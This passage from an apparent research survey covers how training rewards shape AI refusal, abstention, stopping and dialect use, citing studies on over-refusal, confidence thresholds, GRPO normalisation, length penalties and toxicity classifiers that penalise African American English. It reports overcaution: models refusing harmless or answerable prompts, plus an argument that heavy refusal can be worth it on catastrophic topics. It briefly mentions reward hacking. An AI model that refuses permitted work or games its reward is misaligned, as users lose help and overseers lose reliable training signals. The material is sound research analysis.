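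The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 0.930 on Kim and Kumar's combined measure of how often a model responds safely under attack and how often it answers harmless prompts that sound alarming. The same base model scored 0.892 when trained only on the safety of the answer, and 0.910 when trained with one combined reward. TARS-7B, an earlier model almost five times as large, scored 0.909. To make the comparison fair, Kim and Kumar built each of the three 1.5B versions by averaging the weights from four training runs.

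The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so for the same average it is higher when the rates are unequal. A model that responded safely every time but answered only 60% of harmless prompts would score about 0.82, while one at 80% on both would score 0.80. The separate rates are therefore more informative about over-refusal than the combined score. The Skywork scorer also comes from the family in which Fein and colleagues found a heavy penalty on hedging, so the helpfulness reward may have introduced another bias.

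It is also unclear whether harmful reasoning is what helps. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models in nearly the opposite way. They argue that a single safety score for the whole response encourages reward hacking, and replace it with four: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. Harmful content in the reasoning lowers this reward, yet they too report less over-refusal. Neither experiment tests the other's method. Both use a reward that distinguishes the reasoning from the answer, and that may matter more than how harmful the reasoning is. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploratory reasoning might work better than theirs.

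### When over-refusal is worth its price

Someone responsible for preventing a catastrophe may consider all these wrong refusals an acceptable tradeoff. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes a similarly strict view, calling harmlessness "non-negotiable" and labeling any content that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user intends.

Simple arithmetic supports the strict view for the worst harms. Let p be the probability that an answer would enable harm, H the size of that harm and B the benefit of the answer to a harmless user. Refusing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when

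p > B / (B + H)

If the harm is 999 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is one in a thousand. A model that refused a thousand requests to stop a single harmful one would break even, although 999 of its refusals would look like errors on a benchmark.

This justifies a low threshold, but only for a signal that tracks p. For the questions about Python, Christmas lights and school maths, p is practically zero, so refusing them gives no protection at any value of H. A detector that responds to words can also miss a harmful request in neutral language, so a developer who accepts its false alarms may not get the safety that was supposed to justify them.

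The argument is stronger against some of the repairs. In Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning result, answers to harmful requests rose from 8% to 25%, which would be a bad trade for requests about biological weapons. But SorryBench covers 45 risky topics, not all equally serious. A developer could accept more refusals on the few topics where H is enormous and use counterexamples freely elsewhere, but a single λ for all topics does not allow this.

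Even on the most dangerous topics, a model can sometimes respond safely without refusing outright. OpenAI tested its controlled pair on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. The safe-completion version was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about half a point higher on the four-point helpfulness scale. Leaving out the operational detail lowers H while keeping part of B, which raises the threshold for refusing what remains. The averages do not rule out a rare but very serious failure, since 620 prompts are too few to measure a risk of one in a thousand. For the few subjects where one such failure would be intolerable, a developer still has good reason to make its models refuse more often than benchmark results alone would justify.

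## Signals that tell a model to stop

A model can have good reasons to stop that have nothing to do with harm. Developers reward or penalise three such decisions using something they can measure, which often differs from the fact that justifies stopping:

| Decision | Fact that justifies stopping | What the signal usually measures |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | The answer is too likely to be wrong | Whether the answer matches a reference |
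| Declaring a task finished | The work meets the request | An automatic checker's verdict |
| Ending a chain of reasoning | More reasoning would not improve the answer enough | The number of tokens |

### Scoring wrong answers

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On such a test, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so guessing always beats abstaining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

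Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and score accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, then

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when q is above t and negative when q is below t. The break-even confidence, where answering and abstaining have the same expected score, is therefore t.

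With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2 and the model should abstain. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so the model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of −1 and should abstain too.

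Training rewards often implicitly set the probability of being right above which a model should answer rather than abstain. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is 0.5 when right answers score +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. It proposes varying the reward for abstaining with difficulty, from 1 when every attempt at a question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This doubles the gap in expected reward between answering and abstaining, but the two still break even when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold doesn't change.

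*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives an adjustable constant credit for abstaining. With a credit of 0.5, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the model has a 0.75 chance of being correct. The incentives are the same as with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers and no credit for abstaining.

### An incentive does not make confidence accurate

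None of these formulas gives the value of q. Suppose a model behaves as if it had a 95% chance of being right on each of a set of questions, but it gets only 80% of them right. At t = 0.9, answering appears to gain 0.5 points per question but actually loses an average of 1 point. Training can correct this only if the model has some internal information that separates the questions it will get right from the others.

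The grader can be wrong too. If it rejects a share e of correct answers because of their wording, and never accepts a wrong one, the break-even confidence rises from t to t/(1 − e). Rejecting one correct answer in ten raises a threshold of 0.75 to 0.83, and a threshold of 0.9 to 1.0. At a threshold of 1.0, even a model that is certain gains nothing on average by answering.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found that their grading program had marked some correct answers wrong. The program accepted only exact matches to a list of answer forms. A partly AI-assisted human review of 150 responses included 62 that the program had marked wrong, and judged 40 of them correct. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the overall error rate, but it shows how a penalty meant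 for false answers can also fall on correct answers because of their wording.

### Why training can ignore the threshold

One way to use Kalai and colleagues' rule is to put a random threshold in each training prompt and apply the matching penalty. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025, and their model made about as many errors at one threshold as at another. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

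For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right / wrong | 1 / −1 | 1 / −9 |
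| After subtracting the average | 0.5 / −1.5 | 2.5 / −7.5 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.58 / −1.73 |

The division removes the ninefold difference in the penalty. The same thing happens in any group with only two distinct rewards, such as wrong answers and abstentions. The penalty's size makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

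RLEC leaves out the division, but the penalty then grows without limit as t approaches 1, and a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. A common positive factor doesn't change the break-even point, but at b = 1 and t = 0.9 it shrinks the rewards from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9. Training starts at b = 0, where the signal is strongest, and moves gradually to b = 1 for stability.

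They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and general knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with Wu and colleagues' method or with a fixed penalty hardly changed as the threshold rose.

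This is good evidence that one model can learn to respond to a stated penalty, but the incentive worked only partly. A model that answered only when it was at least 90% likely to be right would be right at least 90% of the time. At the highest threshold, the trained model's accuracy was about nine points below that.

### Training that ends in silence

A severe penalty can also teach a model to abstain on everything. At t = 0.9, a model that is right on 60% of questions loses an average of 3 points per question if it answers them all. Abstaining on every question scores much better than that, and is much easier to learn than picking out the questions the model can answer.

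A model that always abstains may not recover, because every response in a group earns 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward no longer changes the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and describes it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Other researchers had reported this problem as an "abstention trap" or as vanishing gradients. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained with the option to abstain ended up always abstaining.

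One way round the trap is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, then let a separate rule decide whether to show the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models this way, by combining the reward for correctness with a Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. With w as the weight on the Brier score,

reward = c − w × (stated confidence − c)²

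where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals q, and it is then q − w × q(1 − q).

The weight w on the Brier penalty has to be small enough that honest attempts score higher than deliberate errors. At w = 2, a model with a 25% chance of being right expects −0.125 points for an honest attempt. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0. At w = 1, the expected reward is q², so it always increases with the chance of being right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* likewise concludes that correctness must have the larger weight. The Brier score is still only an incentive, but it encourages the model to report its confidence on every question instead of only choosing whether to answer.

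### Checking answers with a second model

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to judge its answers. Both used Qwen3-14B, thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and the same scoring rule multiplied by (1 − t), so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the averages over both thresholds were:

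| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning with a threshold-dependent penalty | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Original model's own confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer mistakes. It learned from 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. A simple rescaling of the original confidence score using the same labels did not help, so the benefit came from learning which answers to trust.

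The reinforcement learning runs varied too much between random seeds to establish any gain from a threshold-dependent penalty. In one version, the prompt stated different thresholds but the penalty stayed the same. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions that this model answered by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points when the penalty depended on the threshold. The model's small response to the threshold may therefore come more from the prompt's wording than from the reward.

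Terven and colleagues also left out GRPO's division, so the division cannot explain their weak result. But their reward corresponds to b = 1 from the start, which He and colleagues found can make it harder to learn when to abstain. They also trained on only 504 questions. Both differences make their experiment a weak test of whether reinforcement learning can teach abstention.

The selector did worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong, and a positive score requires fewer than 35%. It still beat the calibrated filter on average, but a system that never answered would have scored higher than either. The researchers had calibrated both on TriviaQA, and the calibration didn't transfer to NQ-Open.

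*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an earlier experiment in which models trained separately for each penalty beat an external threshold when penalties were high, so an outside selector isn't always the better choice. It also summarises evidence that models without such training respond to much besides the stakes. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when its instructions set a threshold of only 10%, which would be right only if its chance of answering correctly was below 10% on those items. In other experiments, adding an "Unknown" option increased abstention on true/false questions, and an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Models made better choices when the researchers split the decision into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

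### Refusing when the documents lack the answer

Many systems search for documents and have a language model answer from them. The model should then abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B for this task. They made questions unanswerable by replacing the relevant documents with distractors, which a search engine ranks highly for the question but which don't contain the answer.

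The reward added points for the correct response and deducted the same number for an incorrect one, with refusal as the correct response to an unanswerable question. A second version added a relevance reward, which was positive only if a ranking model judged the written reasoning more relevant to the question than any single document. The averages over four datasets, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
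|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses when the answer is missing | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Wrong refusals, relevant documents only | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |
| Wrong refusals, distractors added | 17.0 | 46.9 | 36.3 |
| Right answers, relevant documents only | 43.1 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Right answers, distractors added | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |

Correct and incorrect refusals both became much more common. The relevance reward recovered some of the lost answers, but incorrect refusals stayed well above their starting level.

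The true rate of wrong refusals is uncertain. On StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning) with distractors, the paper reports 34.5% right answers and 85.6% wrong refusals for the version with the relevance reward. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. The refusal figure may be a share of the errors instead. If so, wrong refusals still rose on average, though by less, and they fell on some datasets.

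The reward itself may explain part of the rise. Let u be the probability that the documents lack the answer and a the probability that the model's answer would be right. Because correct refusals and correct answers earn the same reward, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever u is greater than a. Suppose u is 40%, and the model finds the answer half the time when it is there. Then a is 30%, so the model maximizes its expected reward by refusing, even though the documents probably contain the answer. The signal therefore measures whether refusing is more likely than answering to be marked correct, which is often true for a model that is weak at finding answers. A larger penalty for refusing answerable questions would make refusing less favorable.

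Rajapakse and de Rijke regard the loss of some answers as an intentional trade-off, since unsupported answers can cause harm in medicine or law. That is a fair argument for a high threshold, but it's less convincing on StrategyQA, where the relevant evidence was present and the model seems to have refused because the evidence didn't state the answer outright.

### Declaring a task finished

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that checks and corrects its own images. The model draws an image for a request such as "four giraffes", examines the result, and either writes an editing instruction or declares the task done. It can edit up to three times. Stopping is justified when the image satisfies the request. During training, an automatic verifier that relies largely on object detection checks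 whether it does.

The main version of the reward includes the quality of the final image, credit for improvements and deductions for damage. It also deducts 0.5 points if the model declares an incorrect image done. A correct declaration earns nothing extra, so under this part of the reward, stopping can only lose points, and the model breaks even only if it is certain the image is correct (a confidence of 1.0).

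In another version, the researchers added a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. If c is the probability that the image is correct, stopping now has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (1 − c) and editing has one of 0.5 × c. These are equal at c = 0.5, so the new penalty alone lowered the break-even to 0.5. A bonus of any size would make stopping more attractive still.

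After 500 training updates, the version with the bonus had a final accuracy of 79, compared with 82 for the main version. Of its 116 failures, 112 were incorrect images that it marked as finished when it might still have repaired them.

The timing of learning may have made this worse. In the main training run, 11% of edits to incorrect images succeeded at first, rising to 38% by the end. Early in training, a model gains little from another edit, so a reward for stopping can teach it to give up before it learns to repair images well.

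The main version scored better, but it didn't learn when to stop either. It always continued until it reached the limit of three edits. After 1,000 updates, it repaired 65% of the images that were wrong at the start and broke 9% of those that were right. In one case, the first image correctly showed four giraffes, but the model counted three, tried to add another and ended with five. A fixed limit is acceptable when edits take little compute and usually help, but without one, the same reward would give the model little incentive to stop.

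GPT-5.5, a capable outside judge, also had difficulty deciding when to stop. It accepted 67 of the untrained model's 163 incorrect images without asking for an edit. The image model's internal representations contained some information about correctness, and a simple classifier on them separated passing from failing images with a score of about 0.8 (chance is 0.5). Fan and colleagues used this classifier for analysis, not to decide when to stop.

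### When the reward for continuing is too large

The opposite failure occurred in *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (Singh and Singh, 2026). The agent, which is not a language model, starts with a box that an object detector has drawn around something in a picture. It adjusts the box until it chooses to stop, for up to 15 steps. Stopping is justified when the box fits the object and further adjustment wouldn't help. The reward measured the overlap between the box and the true outline.

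The first version rewarded the overlap at every step and gave a bonus for stopping. It also penalised any change in the box's velocity from one step to the next. By the 26th round of training, the probability of stopping had fallen below 1% and never recovered. The average overlap during training dropped from 0.42 to 0.21, and the standard measure of detection quality was 0.035, compared with 0.490 for the original detector.

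Singh and Singh mainly blame the reward given at every step. An overlap of 0.42 earned about 0.42 points per step, or 6.3 points over 15 steps. Stopping at once with that overlap would have earned a bonus of about 4.2, and even stopping at an overlap of 0.6 would have earned 6. The agent could therefore earn more reward by continuing with a mediocre box than by stopping.

The motion penalty added to the problem because it penalises the slowing down that a good stop requires. A box approaching its target might move 8 pixels, then 4, then 2. The constant-velocity rule predicts a second move of 8 pixels and a third of 4, so it penalises both of the shorter moves.

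The researchers replaced this rule with a penalty on abrupt changes between one action and the next, and the collapse disappeared. They credit the new penalty, but it measures nearly the same quantity as the old one. If the size of the box stays the same, the gap between the actual and predicted positions is the change in movement from one step to the next, so slowing from 8 pixels to 4 triggers both penalties. The final reward was also based on improvement in overlap instead of overlap itself, so standing still no longer earned a reward. This change probably accounts for more of the recovery.

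The repaired agent stopped after an average of 1.0 to 1.2 steps. Stopping early was sensible, because even in the agent's best setting on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, its adjustments slightly reduced the average overlap. The result shows that a better reward can restore the ability to stop, but it is only weak evidence about whether the agent can recognise a finished box, because the agent hardly ever had a reason to continue.

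### Penalties on the length of reasoning

Written reasoning takes time and money, and some of it is repetition, so a developer may deduct points for each token. A model should stop when more reasoning would not improve the answer enough to justify the extra time and money. A token count reflects the time and money used, but it doesn't measure how much more reasoning would improve the answer.

Models sometimes need the extra steps to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. For Fan and colleagues' image model, extra steps did not raise the score before reinforcement learning. It scored 72 whether it chose when to stop or had to make all three edits.

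An invented example shows how a single penalty treats these cases. The table gives the probability of a right answer after different amounts of reasoning:

| Tokens of reasoning | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 30% |
| 8,000 | 96% | 70% |

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.05 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. The best policy spends 1,000 tokens on the easy problem and 8,000 on the hard one, as it should. If the penalty doubles to 0.1, the best policy for the easy problem stays the same. On the hard problem, 1,000 tokens now give an expected score of −0.05 and every longer option gives −0.10, so the best policy is to stop after 1,000 tokens, and accuracy falls from 70% to 5%.

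The average can hide this loss. On a test with nine easy problems for every hard one, accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 86%, while the average length would drop from 1,700 tokens to 1,000. The model would have practically stopped solving hard problems, but the overall result would look like a moderate 6.5-point drop in accuracy in exchange for 41% fewer tokens.

A developer can tie the penalty to correctness by deducting for length only when the answer is right. A wrong answer then earns 0 whether it is short or long. With a deduction of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the highest-scoring length on the hard problem becomes 4,000 tokens, where accuracy is 30% rather than 5%, but the model still stops too early. The deduction also needs a cap, because a right answer longer than 10,000 tokens would otherwise score worse than a wrong one.

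Another option is to tie the per-token penalty to difficulty, for instance by multiplying it by the share of sampled attempts that succeed. If the model solves the hard problem 70% of the time with 8,000 tokens, the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.07 and the longest option is again the best. Even if the model had returned to 1,000 tokens and a 5% success rate, the penalty would fall to 0.005 and the model would have a strong incentive to reason for longer. The weakness is that the penalty is zero when every attempt fails, so the rule puts no limit on reasoning about a question the model can't answer and should abstain from.

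The training algorithm can undo any of these choices. Suppose four responses to an easy problem are all correct and use 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens, so their rewards differ only because of length. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shortest response has an advantage of 1.34 and the longest −1.34, whether the penalty per 1,000 tokens is 0.1 or 0.0001. In a group where half the answers are right and length isn't penalized, a right answer has an advantage of 1. A penalty that the developer meant as a tie-breaker can therefore influence training as strongly as correctness does. Fan and colleagues avoid extreme cases of this by never dividing by less than 0.1. Removing the division, as He and colleagues do, would also work.

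A reward can also limit length without anyone calling the limit a penalty on reasoning. Rajapakse and de Rijke cut off each response at 500 tokens and deducted 2 points if it had not ended properly. A response that needed 520 tokens to combine evidence from several documents would lose the same 2 points as one that reached the limit by going off topic.

A penalty could target padding more closely if it depended on when the model settles on the right answer. A developer could interrupt the reasoning at several points, ask for an answer each time, and penalise only the tokens written after the answer had become right and stayed right. This would not penalise the long derivation that a hard problem needs, but it would penalise checking. Suppose a final check leaves the answer unchanged on 95 problems out of 100 and corrects a mistake on the other five. On the 95, the check looks like padding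 if the answer was already right, but it adds an average of 0.05 points per problem across all 100. The check is worth keeping if that gain outweighs the extra computation. The developer can establish this only by comparing accuracy with and without the check, because a single chain of reasoning doesn't show the average gain.

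## Toxicity penalties that respond to dialect

Developers penalise toxicity to stop a model from insulting and abusing people. A widely used toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a classifier that Alphabet's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments labelled by crowdworkers. It treats a text as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore receive a larger penalty than a vicious one in coded language.

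Such a score can act on a language model in four places:

- Data filtering removes high-scoring documents before training.
- Steering shifts the model's word probabilities towards low-scoring text while it writes.
- Output filtering generates several answers and keeps the one with the lowest score.
- In reinforcement learning, the score enters the reward as a deduction. Kim and Kumar's reward for safe answers, 1 minus a classifier's harm score, is an example.

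Only the last is strictly a penalty, but all four move the model away from whatever raises the classifier's score. Besides abuse, that can include a dialect, a swear word used for emphasis, or the name of a minority group.

### Labels that followed dialect

The early evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a variety spoken by many African Americans that has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested the toxicity classifier Perspective on the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless. Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

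They then examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that researchers commonly used to train toxicity classifiers. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the first (0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on the second wrongly labeled 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

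The first classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%. It misclassified only 5.7% of all AAE tweets but 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, so at most about 12% of the AAE tweets were labelled non-offensive. The classifier could therefore classify almost every AAE tweet as offensive and still have high accuracy. If annotators also mislabelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true false-alarm rate was even higher.

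The dialect estimate comes from a model that recognises vocabulary, so some of the correlation may reflect words that count as signs of both AAE and offence. But Sap and colleagues also applied the classifier to tweets from people who had reported their own race, and it gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white ones. As they acknowledge, this comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

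### What detoxifying did to language models

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic text, two kinds of steering, and output filtering. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, where higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well. Some tweets were in African American English (AAE), each paired with a white-aligned version for comparison. Others mentioned minorities with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

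With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The other method, GeDi, has an adjustable strength, much like the weight λ on a penalty. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. At GeDi's highest strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models lost more quality when the prompt was in AAE, and strayed from the prompt's topic especially often. This test used only 50 prompts per dialect. Judges unfamiliar with AAE may also have rated fluency and style unreliably, though that wouldn't affect the perplexity results.

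Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. With that filter, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 17%, as measured by Perspective. But the model also became worse at predicting text, and the decline was greater for AAE than for white-aligned English, and for text about women than for text about men. Before filtering, the model had predicted text about male and female actors equally well.

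Human judges agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but their ratings of the remaining toxicity differed from Perspective's. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs with very high toxicity scores were false alarms. Among the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained "gay". Perspective flagged toxic continuations from this model for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts, but human ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects. A developer who kept training against Perspective at that point would mainly remove harmless text.

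Welbl and colleagues also proved that such damage may barely raise the loss. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(1/n) log ε per token. For example, if a filter accepts each text about one minority with a probability of only 0.01, the loss on 100-token texts rises by at most 0.046 per token, which would be easy to dismiss.

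### Reward models on paired dialects

The earlier experiments used toxicity classifiers and older methods. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models of the kind developers use for preference training. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE with a program that applies rules of grammar and pronunciation.

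All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often when the text was in African American English (AAE). The drop averaged 4 percentage points, with a maximum of 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that revealed a partner's phone PIN, but scored the answer with the PIN higher when the question and answers were in AAE.

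A uniform penalty on dialect would lower the scores of two AAE answers equally, so it wouldn't affect a model's accuracy at choosing between them. Mire and colleagues therefore also compared the scores of AAE and standard English versions of the same answer. Every model scored the standard version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The preference persisted when the user's prompt was in AAE, so training on these scores would discourage a policy from replying in the user's dialect.

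The result depends heavily on the rewriting program. AAE-speaking students rated its pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six models significantly preferred the standard version and nine significantly preferred AAE. Those texts had no prompts and are unlike chatbot answers, so this test is imperfect too. But the reversal suggests that some of the penalty in the main experiment was for awkward or misspelt text. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting could help to separate that from a penalty for dialect.

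*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to reasoning problems in standard English and in AAE. Eight showed a significant difference, but its direction varied by task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in AAE. The effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. In a separate test, single words typical of the dialects, such as "wanna", scored higher than words typical of standard English, which a simple penalty on dialect words can't explain.

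Yang varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. The experiment shows that reward models respond to dialect, but it is weaker evidence than Mire and colleagues' that they would train a model to avoid it, because lowering the scores of all answers to the same question equally has no effect on the policy.

### How preference training changes replies

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, looked at what training does to the policy itself. They followed ten open models through each stage of training and asked whether a stage favoured replies in the user's own variety of English. For a pair of replies that differ only in dialect, let g be the amount by which a training stage raised a reply's log-probability per token. Their measure is

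matching bonus = [g(dialect reply) − g(standard reply)] for a dialect user − [g(dialect reply) − g(standard reply)] for a standard-English user

A positive bonus means the stage favoured the dialect reply more when the user wrote in that dialect. For AAE, direct preference optimisation gave a negative bonus in nine of the ten models. In OLMo-2-7B it was −0.018 per token, which changes the odds by a factor of about six over a 100-token reply. After adjusting for how likely each reply was beforehand, Kou and colleagues found that the update favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) in all ten models. But they chose this test after registering their plans. The planned analysis gave a result in the same direction in nine models but was conclusive in only two.

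This difference isn't visible in the replies, because the trained models answer nearly everyone in standard English. They can still write in other dialects. When asked for AAE, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default.

A policy can also favor standard English before preference training begins. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models all assigned higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one, even after AAE text.

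### Other languages and harmless uses of harsh words

Evidence from other languages mostly concerns classifiers and language models, not reward models. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) describes a study in which models linked speakers of German dialects such as Bavarian with more negative adjectives.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, on hateful texts and harmless texts that use the same vocabulary. The systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

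Sabadin and colleagues also use HateCheck, an earlier English test suite, to distinguish errors on harmless swearing from errors on slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way. All four systems tested on HateCheck handled harmless swearing, like "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly, but their accuracy on friendly uses of slurs was only between 18% and 40%. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this gap to training data, where harmless swearing is common and friendly uses of slurs are rare.

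### Labels, samples and classifiers

The errors can have three sources, and each needs a different fix. Annotators may mislabel harmless text in a dialect as toxic. The sample may contain too few harmless examples of a dialect or group, even if every label is right. The classifier may also rely on dialect more than the data justify.

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect changes annotators' labels. They collected ratings of 1,351 tweets, showing some annotators each tweet's estimated dialect and asking others to consider the author's likely race. The share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive to someone fell from 42.5% without either prompt to 33.1% with the dialect information and 30.1% with the race question. They did not train a new classifier on these labels, so the effect on a penalty is unknown. Some annotators may also have changed their answers to avoid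 seeming prejudiced, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can reinforce annotators' biases.

Better labels cannot fix a skewed sample. The smaller of the two Twitter collections started from a list of 1,000 hate speech terms, so harsh vocabulary was bound to be common in it. People who write abusive comments also often name the group they are attacking, so "Muslim" or "gay" can be a good predictor of toxicity even in a correctly labelled set. As with refusal triggers, the remedy is to add harmless texts with the same words or grammar.

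Kou and colleagues tested how many preference pairs it can take to change a model's use of dialect. In each added pair, the preferred reply was in AAE or Singlish and the rejected reply said the same thing in standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, 14% of the total, had no detectable effect on dialect features outside those pairs. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the total, the model began to match its users' dialect slightly more, but it also inserted dialect into replies to users who wrote in standard English. Its Singlish replies used up to nine times as many of the trained features as the user had.

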